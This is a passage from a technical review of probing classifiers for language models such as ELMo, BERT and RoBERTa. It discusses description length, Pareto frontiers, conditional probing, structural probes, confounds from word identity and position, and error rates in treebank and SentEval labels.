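Without a probe, the message would take 16 bits. Probes trained on all eight words might score equally well on new text, but B's code is longer because its probe needed more examples. Description length thus measures how many bits it takes to convey the labels, including the extra bits needed because the probe has to learn to predict them.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tagging data and control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in kilobits:

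| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones when it reads the word vectors, because a word's random tag never depends on context and its real tag sometimes does. Yet the real tags take little more than half as many bits to encode. After seeing some nouns, the probe can recognise others, but it has to learn the random tags word by word.

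This result held for all ten probe sizes Voita and Titov tried, whereas accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the control task in eight of the ten. They describe code lengths as stable across settings, but this holds only for the real task. Its online code stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, while the control task's ranged from 275 to 438.

They also tried a variational code, which includes the probe's weights in the code length and prunes units that don't shorten the total. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable probe size by hand.

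In a second experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Tagging accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. If neither network loses any of its input, both have the same mutual information with the tags, so the extra 102 kilobits must reflect how much harder the tags are to learn from the random network.

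However, code length depends on the learner as well as the vectors. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that an online code varies with the learning algorithm and includes no explicit penalty for complexity. Voita and Titov nevertheless subtract the final probe's cross-entropy from the online code and treat the remainder as the length needed to describe the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this reading some support by proving that an online code's excess length is an upper bound on the trained network's description length. But that description length also depends on the training algorithm, so code lengths are comparable only when the probe, the training procedure and the data are the same.

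Researchers still use this method. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it because ordinary probe scores depend heavily on settings. Barez and colleagues recommend considering it alongside simple probes and random baselines.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that the variational code depends on which weights the researcher assumes in advance to be likely, so a researcher could choose assumptions that give a favoured probe a shorter code. They propose reporting accuracy and complexity separately, because either alone gives absurd results. Maximising accuracy alone turns probing into ordinary tagger-building, while minimising complexity alone favours one-hot vectors, because they encode word identity directly and word identity is the best single clue to a tag.

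One approach is to train many probes on each representation and plot their accuracy against their complexity. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and accuracies of 80, 85 and 83 per cent. The third can be discarded because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The first two are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other probe is both simpler and more accurate than either of them. Pareto optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the representation in one number.

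The plot shows how accurate a probe can be at each level of complexity, so the definition of complexity matters. For linear probes, one of their measures is the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which reflects the matrix's overall size. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels among word tokens and measure how many the probe can memorise. Unlike a control task, this shuffling breaks the link between word type and label, and they score the probe on its training data.

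When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, both fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at predicting part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity allowed. In English, looking up each word's tag in the training data scored 86 per cent. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute these results to the task and recommend a harder one, predicting the whole dependency tree. For this they used a parser without the component that would let it process context by itself. BERT had a higher hypervolume than fastText in English (0.57 against 0.40) and Finnish (0.51 against 0.38). Marathi was an exception (0.25 against 0.27), perhaps because its treebank has only about 3,000 training words.

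### What a layer adds to the word

Hewitt and colleagues build on a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. The researcher first chooses a family V of probes, such as all linear ones. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average cost, in bits, that any probe in V can achieve when predicting T from R. Usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

V-information measures how well the best probe in a chosen family, V, can do. If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase it, as decrypting a message does for a reader who can't break codes. Unlike description length, V-information doesn't account for how many examples the probe needs.

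Hewitt and colleagues use it to ask what a layer adds to a baseline B, such as the word's context-independent vector. The usual method compares a probe on the layer with a probe on B:

Perf(R) − Perf(B)

This can mislead. Imagine a layer that encodes the tag only when the word leaves it in doubt, such as whether *drink* is a noun or a verb. Because most words aren't ambiguous, this layer would score below the word vector, though it holds exactly what the word vector lacks. Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline:

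Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean that the probe receives both vectors side by side, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the missing one. The score now measures only the information that the layer adds, so it doesn't drop when the layer leaves something out.

The two methods gave different results for RoBERTa, a 2019 encoder similar to BERT. Hewitt and colleagues predicted the 17 universal tags with linear probes. A probe on the word vectors left 0.336 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.117 on layer 4 and 0.161 on layer 12. By the usual subtraction, the advantage over the word vectors falls from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 at layer 12, which would suggest that the upper layers lose grammatical information. When the probes also received the word vectors, the uncertainty was 0.109 bits with layer 4 and 0.116 with layer 12, compared with 0.335 with the word vectors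 alone. The advantage then barely changes, from 0.226 to 0.219 bits, so the upper layers mostly lose information that the word already supplied.

Conditional probing also helps in comparing ELMo's layers, where the first had higher accuracy and the second had higher selectivity. The usual subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. This halves the first layer's lead, so Hewitt and Liang were right that easier access to word identity explains part of it. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors didn't change the trend across layers.

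Researchers still use the concept of usable information to study grammar. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applies it to part of speech, case and gender in a Persian language model given sentences in other languages.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, brings back the data-processing inequality as a ceiling. The floor is what simple features of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can. Garg reports how much of the gap a probe recovers:

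(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on a small transformer trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the simulated data changed, a probe's R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe still recovered about 80 per cent of the gap between them. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have suggested that the representation had got worse, because the raw gain over the floor roughly halved. For most published probes of language models, Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, so those results are approximate.

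### Usable by the probe, not used by the model

In all these measures, "usable" means usable by the probe. If two models share their first ten layers, they produce identical vectors at layer 10, so description length, the Pareto frontier and conditional probing will give the same results for both, even if one model's later layers depend on part of speech and the other's ignore it. Better statistics can't reveal this difference, because none of the calculations includes the later layers.

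A probe that resembles part of the model can still find information the model doesn't use. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies models that process speech, and measures usable information about prosody, such as intonation. It uses linear classifiers because the model's final output step is also linear. It describes some of this information as "represented and linearly accessible, yet unused". To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the representation and observe the output, as they do in removal experiments.

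## Is the probe reading grammar, or something that goes along with grammar?

Suppose a probe reads the vector for *soup* in "the chef tasted the soup" and correctly outputs "noun". The vector may represent grammatical category, but it may just identify the word, which is nearly always a noun, or record that the previous word was *the*. If the probe also has to find the word's head, *tasted*, it can use the fact that a word's head is usually close by, or that soup is something people taste. Word identity, neighbouring words, position and meaning all go along with grammar, so a probe can score well by reading any of them, even if the model has no representation of syntax.

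This problem is called confounding. When two properties vary together, a result that seems to be about one may come from the other. Control tasks detect one version of it, in which the probe memorises a tag for each word. But even a probe that memorises nothing can get the answer from information about meaning or position in the vector. To distinguish these cues from grammar, researchers need text in which meaning and position don't predict the grammar. Much of this work has looked for whole syntactic trees, using a method called the structural probe.

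### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the geometry of a model's vectors reflects the parse tree. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the same work, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". *Chef* is the subject of *was*, so the two are one edge apart. *Store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four edges away in the tree.

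The probe consists of a table of weights, B, that maps each word's vector to a new one. After this mapping, the squared distance between words i and j is

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Training adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances. For a sentence of n words, the error is

(1/n²) Σ |tree distance(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|

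summed over all pairs of words.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, and geometry may explain why. If a verb has three dependents, each is one edge from the verb and two edges from the other dependents. Plain distances can't reproduce this, because two points that are 1 from the verb and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and a third point can't be opposite both. With squared distances, the three dependents can lie in perpendicular directions from the verb. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2.

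Hewitt and Manning turn the distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of the treebank's edges that appear in this tree. It is called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) because it ignores which word is the head and what the relation is. Suppose the probe's distances for "dogs chase cats" are 1.2 between *dogs* and *chase*, 0.9 between *chase* and *cats*, and 1.0 between *dogs* and *cats*. The two shortest links join *cats* to each of the other words. Only the link between *chase* and *cats* is correct, so the score is 50 per cent.

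These are some of the results on the Penn Treebank:

| Vectors or rule | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Rule: link each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

Increasing B's output beyond 64 or 128 numbers per word brought no further gain, although the original vectors have 1,024.

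Linking each word to the next recovers nearly half of the edges in the parse trees, so a probe can recover many edges from position alone. The probe on BERT-large scores almost 23 points above the best baseline, which is good evidence that BERT's training produced information useful for recovering trees. But that information could include a lot about which words go together in meaning.

### Nonsense words

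In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tried to remove the meaning from sentences while keeping their grammar. In the test sentences of an English treebank, they replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words such as *povicated* and *briticists*, which made the sentences read like Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Each invented word had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, and words like *your* stayed in place, so each sentence's correct syntax tree didn't change.

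They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then tested them on both ordinary and nonsense sentences. One was the structural probe. The other, the perceptron probe, learns the same kind of mapping but is trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree.

The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. With BERT's vectors, it still beat a baseline that combined fastText vectors with position information by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. They compared the models with a rule that ignores the words and always outputs the most typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this rule shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 on the nonsense sentences, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to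 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by a rule that links each word to the next.

These leads are small even on ordinary sentences, partly because the task is so simplified. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation labels that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell count in Universal Dependencies raises the number of possible trees to over a billion.

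The drop shows that the probes relied on something that invented words lack, but this need not be meaning. The vector of a real verb like *devour* may also reflect grammatical facts, such as that it takes an object, which a model could not have learned about *povicate*. The probes were not trained on invented words either. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell would have preferred to train them on nonsense too, but had too few invented words. They accept that the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes and make no claim about how much syntax BERT encodes.

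### Real words in the wrong places

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, avoided both difficulties by using real words and retraining the probes on the altered text. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with words that had the same tag, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents elsewhere in the treebank. With two thirds replaced, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V." became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls".

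Arps and colleagues used linear probes to look for phrases instead of dependency edges. In one task, the probe receives the vectors of two words side by side and names the type of the smallest phrase that contains both. In another, it labels each word with the type of its phrase and its position in that phrase, such as the beginning of a noun phrase. In the third, the outputs of three probes are combined into a complete phrase-structure tree. The table compares RoBERTa with a baseline that keeps BERT's trained word vectors but has random weights in the layers above them. It gives scores on the original text and on the same text with two thirds of the words replaced.

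| Task | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, altered | Baseline, original | Baseline, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared phrase (accuracy) | 82.8 | 77.4 | 59.4 | 54.3 |
| Phrase type and place (accuracy) | 91.2 | 87.1 | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Complete tree (F1) | 82.6 | 72.8 | 51.4 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa's scores fell, but so did the baseline's. The baseline's word vectors carry information about meaning, so its scores could have fallen because the altered text lost clues from meaning or because it became harder in other ways. But the baseline's upper layers are untrained, so RoBERTa's lead over it roughly measures what trained layers add. That lead went from 23.4 to 23.1 points on the first task, grew on the second, and shrank from 31.2 to 28.1 on complete trees. RoBERTa therefore kept at least nine tenths of its lead on each task, whereas BERT's structural probe kept less than half of its lead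 on invented words. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence in defence of syntactic probing. However, the swaps mainly broke the links in meaning between words. Each replacement came from a matching grammatical context, so a word's identity was still a good clue to its tag.

The altered sentences are also not always grammatical, as the stray *s* in the example suggests. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) restricted the swaps to content words and added rules for each of five languages, such as changing *an* to *a* where the next word requires it. Annotators judged 78 per cent of a sample of the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier method. Probes for dependency trees kept most of their accuracy on the new sentences. Accuracy fell more for decoders than for encoders, and more for finding a word's head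 than for naming the relation between the two words.

GPT-2, which scored below a simple rule on invented words, is also a decoder, so the evidence that a syntactic signal survives is strongest for encoders, the models researchers have studied most. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in language models and finds that BERT and its variants account for 58 per cent of all results.

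### Words the probe has already seen

A word's meaning and its usual label both go along with grammar. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how far usual labels could explain the results of edge probing. An edge probe receives the vector of a word or phrase, or of a pair of them, and predicts a label. For each of 17 datasets, Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, because a probe could get these right by memorizing them. They then removed these items and tested the probes on the rest.

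They put the share of such items at 97.1 per cent for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank. That seems too high to be the share of items with only one tag, since many of the most common English words, such as *that*, take several. The figure is probably closer to the share of test tokens whose word and tag occur together somewhere in the training data. If so, it overstates what memory alone could achieve, because a probe would still need to distinguish between the tags of an ambiguous word.

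The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on BERT and on an untrained copy. The scores for all items are calculated from the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Penn Treebank task | Items removed | BERT, all items | BERT, remaining | Untrained, all items | Untrained, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.1% | 96.8 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| Type of dependency | 62.2% | 86.6 | 78.6 | 52.6 | 33.6 |
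| Whether two words share an edge | 68.0% | 68.9 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 63.1 |

On part of speech, BERT's lead over the untrained network grew from about 31 points on the full test set to 59 on the cleaned one. The untrained network's score depended heavily on familiar words, so the full test set understated how much better BERT's vectors were. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes can separate trained from untrained networks once the test data are clean, so more elaborate measures such as description length may be unnecessary.

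Yet only about 1,600 of the 56,684 tagging items remain after familiar words are removed, and most are probably words that the probe never saw in training. BERT's own, much larger training data probably included many of them. Its vector for one of these words may resemble the vectors of nouns simply because the word is usually a noun. Removing familiar words therefore rules out memorising by the probe, but it doesn't show that BERT used the sentence to determine the tag.

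The results for edges are much weaker. BERT led by little more than a point on the remaining items, and RoBERTa scored slightly below its untrained copy. The probe's design may partly explain this, because the probe receives the average of the two words' vectors. A linear probe on an average can only add up one score for each word, so it cannot check whether the two fit together. Arps and colleagues got significantly better results in all their experiments by placing the vectors side by side. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra used an MLP probe on the averages, BERT scored 86.7 on the remaining edges and the untrained network 80.1.

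### Distance and intervening nouns

In ordinary text most edges are short, so a probe that favours nearby words will usually be right. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences where favouring nearby words causes errors. They trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained polar probes, which extend structural probes by using the angle between words to represent the type and direction of each relation. They used a treebank and 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

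Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points at a distance of just three words. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly. Depth in the tree also mattered. On edges ten levels down, the trained probes did about as well as the model's raw distances without the mapping B. But when a clause sits inside another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb are also the closest together. Accuracy rose with depth in these sentences, so distance seems to matter more than depth.

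A single intervening noun can make the probe produce a wrong tree. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. The errors were more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural. The probe's output evidently reflects number agreement, a grammatical cue that doesn't help when both nouns match the verb. Ungrammatical verbs made the errors even more frequent.

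The blog post on the structural probe had reported more encouraging results. In four sentences with more and more nouns between subject and verb, the probe still kept the two close on BERT-large. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that intervening nouns were indeed less of a problem for BERT-large, perhaps because its vector for the subject can reflect the verb that follows.

A word's predictability made little difference to the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context. If the probes depended mainly on familiar combinations of meaning, they should have done worse on surprising words. Together with the results from swapped words, this suggests that much of the drop on "Jabberwocky" sentences came from the invented words being unknown rather than from the sentences making no sense.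 The comparison is indirect, since the models differ and ordinary text is rarely as strange as the nonsense sentences.

Overall, the trained probes still recovered edges far more accurately than a rule based on distance. Their errors may come from training data dominated by adjacent words, from a linear map that can't capture how a model encodes trees, or from the model itself. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that probing results for 32 models failed to predict how well those models did on tests of grammar, so a probe's errors are not a reliable guide to the model's.

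The effect of distance also complicates claims about how a tree develops from layer to layer. Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) applied structural probes to successive layers of BERT in *Derivational Probing*. They could recover the edges inside subjects, objects and other phrases from lower layers than the edges joining the main verb to its dependents, and they interpret this as BERT building the tree from the bottom up. But the verb's edges also tend to be longer. In one of their examples, "The concert caused a major stir", *caused* is three words from its object, while no edge inside a noun phrase spans more than two. BERT may simply need more layers to relate words that are further apart.

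### Predicting the vector from the features

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) compares correlated features directly by reversing the probe. Its encoding probe takes features of a word as input and predicts the model's vector. For text, the lexical feature set is the word's fastText vector. The syntactic set contains the word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree and position, along with the depth of the whole tree and the length of the sentence.

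A linear regression predicts each vector from both sets, and the researchers calculate the share of variation that it leaves unexplained:

UV = Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

They then remove each set in turn and refit the regression. Suppose UV is 0.50 with both sets, 0.54 without the syntactic features and 0.62 without the lexical ones. Then 4 per cent of the total variation is explained only by the syntactic features, and 12 per cent only by the lexical ones. Neither figure includes variation that either set could explain. Conditional probing also controls for word identity, but it measures how well a probe predicts the tag rather than how much of the vector each set of features explains.

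On BERT, removing either set raised UV at every layer, and removing the lexical set raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that correlations with the lexical features can't fully account for the syntactic information in the vectors. They are more cautious about which set contributes more, because a larger set of features can explain more. In a speech model, compressing the lexical set from 100 numbers to 25 reduced its contribution to about 57 per cent of the original.

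Even the independent contribution of syntax is open to doubt, because the syntactic set includes position and sentence length. BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so these features could help predict its vectors without any grammar. The part-of-speech labels may also give the regression information about the word itself that it couldn't get from the lexical set, since a linear probe on the fastText vectors predicted part of speech with only 62.8 per cent accuracy. A stricter test of what the sentence's grammar contributes would put position and length in their own set and add each word's most frequent tag to the lexical features.

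## How accurate are the labels that probes are scored against?

Probes being compared often differ in accuracy by a percentage point or less, and the labels' error rate may be higher than that. This error rate depends largely on how researchers produced the labels.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to label text is for people to tag it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 English letters written between 1690 and 1784. One annotator prepared the tags, a second checked them, and the two settled unclear cases together.

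Having people correct a program's tags is cheaper than having them tag the text from scratch, and the Penn Treebank project worked this way. Its first tagger, PARTS, had an error rate of 3 to 5 per cent. PARTS also used a different set of tags, and Marcus estimates that converting them to Penn tags added errors on about 4 per cent of words, so 7 to 9 per cent of the tags were wrong before anyone corrected them. The PARTS tags did not distinguish infinitives from most present-tense forms, or prepositions from particles. The wrong tags that *buck* and *up* first received in the treebank's sentence about managers and "nervous newcomers" fit this pattern. Later taggers assigned Penn tags directly and mistagged 2 to 6 per cent of words.

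The treebank's syntactic trees, which structural probes try to recover, also began as program output. A parser called Fidditch produced fragments of trees, and annotators corrected and joined them. Annotators later proofread over a million words at about 4,000 words an hour. At that speed they could catch gross errors but could not check where every prepositional phrase attached.

Researchers can also skip the correction and treat the output of a tagger or parser as the truth. These automatic labels take almost no effort to produce, so researchers can probe a model on hundreds of thousands of sentences that nobody has annotated.

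### How often annotators disagree

At the start of the Penn Treebank project, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tagged eight 2,000-word samples as an experiment. Each annotator tagged four samples from scratch and corrected an automatic tagger's output on the other four. The researchers then compared the annotators' tags with one another and with a benchmark version of the texts that the researchers had carefully corrected by hand.

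| | Tagging from scratch | Correcting the tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between two annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Much of the disagreement in the correcting task came from one text that repeatedly used a symbol to stand for chemical and other formulas. The guidelines did not explain how to tag that symbol. Without this text, disagreement fell to 3.5 per cent.

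Marcus concludes that correcting a tagger's output is faster, more consistent and more accurate than tagging from scratch. Manning (2011), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, suspects that some of the extra consistency comes from annotators adopting the tagger's choices. An annotator has to decide to overrule a plausible tag, and two annotators who leave the same mistake in place count as agreeing.

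The experiment's figures give this suspicion some support. If two annotators never make different mistakes on the same word, the rate at which they make the same mistake is their error rate minus half their disagreement rate. For tagging from scratch, that is 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8 per cent of words, or a third of each annotator's errors. For correcting the tagger's tags, it is 4.0 − 2.05 = 1.95 per cent, or about half. Correcting seems to have reduced annotators' individual mistakes but not their shared ones, as we would expect if they deferred to the tagger. The evidence is limited because there were only four annotators and any mistake in the benchmark would also look like a shared error. The benchmark may also favour the tagger, PARTS, because the researchers derived it from the tags of the Brown Corpus, from which PARTS had learned.

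Manning finds further signs in the finished treebank that annotators deferred to the tagger. They could give a word two tags when they were unsure, but did so for only 147 words, about 0.01 per cent of the total. In other doubtful cases, they must have chosen arbitrarily or accepted the tagger's choice. The treebank also wrongly tags many past participles as past tense when they are not next to an auxiliary verb. The tagger probably made this mistake and the annotators overlooked it.

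Annotators can agree more closely than this. Manning cites work in the English Constraint Grammar tradition in which annotators agreed on up to 99.3 per cent of words before discussing their differences. Their guidelines were exhaustive and simplified some decisions, for example by treating every *-ing* participle before a noun as an adjective. Accuracy also depends on expertise. When Tichý and colleagues asked two people to identify four nouns in Middle English texts, where spelling varies widely, a postgraduate student scored 93 per cent and a professor 99.

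### When the tagger and the treebank differ

Early releases of the Penn Treebank came with an estimate that about 3 per cent of the tags were wrong. By 2011 the best taggers matched the treebank's tags on just over 97 per cent of words, and many researchers regarded this as the limit of human consistency. Manning doubted that it was the limit, because both the taggers and the treebank contained mistakes that were easy to spot.

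To find the causes of the remaining errors, Manning examined 100 words that the Stanford tagger and the treebank tagged differently. When a case was hard to classify, he split it between two classes.

| Class | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The treebank's tag is wrong | 15.5% | *hit* in "Our market got hit" has the tag for a verb's base form, not a past participle |
| The treebank is inconsistent or has no rule | 28.0% | *'30s* in "the '30s" is sometimes a number and sometimes a plural noun |
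| The tag is underspecified or unclear | 12.0% | *discontinued* in "discontinued operations" could be an adjective or a participle |
| The tag depends on wider context | 19.5% | *set* in "They set up absurd situations" could be present or past |
| The tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16.0% | *overnight* is an adverb, but the tagger chose adjective |
| The word never had this tag in the training data | 4.5% | *slash* as a noun |
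| The word was not in the training data | 4.5% | *substandard* |

The first three classes, which concern the labels and not the tagger, make up 55.5 per cent of the tagger's apparent errors. The tagger differed from the treebank on about 2.7 per cent of words, so in this analysis the clearly wrong tags amount to about 0.4 per cent of all words, the inconsistent ones to 0.8 per cent and the underspecified ones to 0.3 per cent.

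The treebank's real error rate is probably higher, because the sample leaves out every wrong tag that the tagger also produced. The tagger must have repeated such errors fairly often, since it learned from text with the same kinds of mistakes. Manning also expects the tagger to match inconsistent labels about half the time by chance, which would put the share of words with such labels nearer 1.5 per cent. These figures are rough because they rest on one person's judgement of 100 cases.

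Manning then wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct the tags automatically. The rules rely on the treebank's trees, which Manning considers much more carefully and consistently annotated than its tags. One rule, for the word *that*, matched 285 times. After the tagger was retrained on corrected text, its accuracy on a corrected test set was 97.67 per cent, compared with 97.32 before.

### Slips, systematic errors and unsettled cases

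A wrong tag may be a random slip. In one list of names, the treebank correctly tags the *M.* in "Joseph M. Blanchard" as a proper noun but tags the *A.* in "Malcolm A. Hammerton" as a common noun. Nothing about the second name explains the difference, and another annotator would probably have noticed the error. Having several people annotate the same text should therefore remove most slips.

Comparing annotators' work is less effective at catching systematic errors than slips. Systematic errors recur in similar circumstances, such as when past participles are tagged as past tense. If every annotator corrects the output of the same tagger, they may all miss the same mistakes. But because these errors follow a pattern, a rule can often find and correct them. A probe can also learn the pattern, so systematic errors and slips pose different problems for researchers interpreting its score.

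Some words have no settled part of speech. In "worth the search", *worth* takes an object like a preposition but in some ways behaves like an adjective. The first Penn guidelines classified it as a preposition when it came before an amount, and a later manual mostly treated it as an adjective. Of its 114 occurrences in the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text, 10 are tagged as prepositions, 65 as adjectives and 39 as nouns. Most of the noun tags are right, as in "net worth", but the preposition and adjective tags often occur in the same construction. Adopting one tag by convention would make the labels consistent, but Manning argues that this choice would be a matter of convenience and would not establish what *worth* really is.

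Taggers make systematic errors too. Muñoz-Ortiz, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Parsing linearizations appreciate PoS tags*, trained taggers on 16 treebanks and described their errors with two quantities:

p(error | t) = E_t / C_t

p(e | t, error) = E_t→e / E_t

Here C_t is the number of words whose correct tag is t, E_t is the number of those words the tagger got wrong, and E_t→e is the number it tagged as e. Suppose a text has 1,000 common nouns and a tagger gets 40 wrong, 30 of them by calling them proper nouns. The chance of an error on a common noun is then 0.04, and the chance that such an error produces a proper-noun tag is 0.75. If the errors were purely random, every tag would have a similar error rate and the wrong answers would be spread across the other tags. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues needed realistic errors for their parsing experiments, so they used these estimates instead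 of changing tags at random.

In English, the same pairs of tags cause trouble for both people and programs:

| Often confused | Example |
|---|---|
| Common noun and proper noun | *mart* in "K mart" |
| Noun and adjective | *substandard* in "substandard construction" |
| Adjective and participle | *discontinued* in "discontinued operations" |
| Past tense and past participle | *worried* in "political concerns also worried New England Electric" |
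| Preposition and particle | *up* in "run up a hill" and "run up a bill" |
| Conjunction and relative pronoun | *that* in "collections that the Illinois Appellate Court has estimated" |

### The automatic labels in SentEval

SentEval is a widely used collection of tests for sentence vectors. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, created its ten probing tasks from sentences in books. Three of the tasks are to predict the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether its object is singular or plural. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. The labels for these three tasks come from the Stanford Parser, without human correction.

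One of the researchers, who had linguistic training, checked 200 test sentences for each task and found that the parser's labels were right for only 85 to 88 per cent of them. The paper's results table lists these figures as "human" upper bounds, so they are easy to mistake for people's scores on the task.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) later tested whether models encode properties that their task does not require. For this they needed sentences with a fixed tense or number. They also used a Stanford parser, and checked how often their procedure reproduced SentEval's labels.

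| Property | Labels judged correct by Conneau and colleagues | Labels reproduced by Ravichander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 85.0% | 89.4% |
| Subject number | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Object number | 86.5% | 88.2% |

The two columns measure different things. When the two procedures give different labels, either could be wrong. They also define tense differently. Conneau and colleagues count only present-tense and past-tense forms, while Ravichander and colleagues also count *-ing* forms as present tense and past participles as past tense. "She has gone" could therefore be labeled present because of *has* or past because of *gone*, so some of the mismatches may come from different definitions.

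Agreement doesn't show that a label is right either. If both sets of subject-number labels were 88 per cent correct and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 79 per cent of sentences (0.88² + 0.12²). They actually agree on almost 88 per cent. Either the two procedures often make the same mistakes, or the labels are more accurate than the hand check indicated. The second is possible because a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five points.

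Other evidence also suggests that the parser's mistakes follow a pattern. Conneau and colleagues trained one of their sentence encoders to produce the same parser's trees for different text. A classifier using the encoder's vectors matched 95.1 per cent of the subject-number labels, though only 88 per cent of the labels in the hand-checked sample were correct. Conneau and colleagues conclude that the encoder "learned to mimic the parser errors".

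*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) reports that SentEval often labels a subject as plural when it is a singular name ending in *-s*. Its five examples are *Zeus*, *Jess*, *Lois*, *Tomas* and *Justus*. In "Justus was an unusual man", the verb shows that the subject is singular. The parser may have relied on the final *-s*, as the flexible probe on ELMo seems to have done when it classified *Dataproducts* as plural. The paper reports numerous cases like these but does not count them.

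They left subject number out of their discussion because of these errors but kept tense and object number, whose labels were slightly less accurate than those for subject number in the original hand check. The differences are too small to rank the three tasks, but they give no reason to trust the tense and object number labels more.

### Stanza's parses as the correct answers

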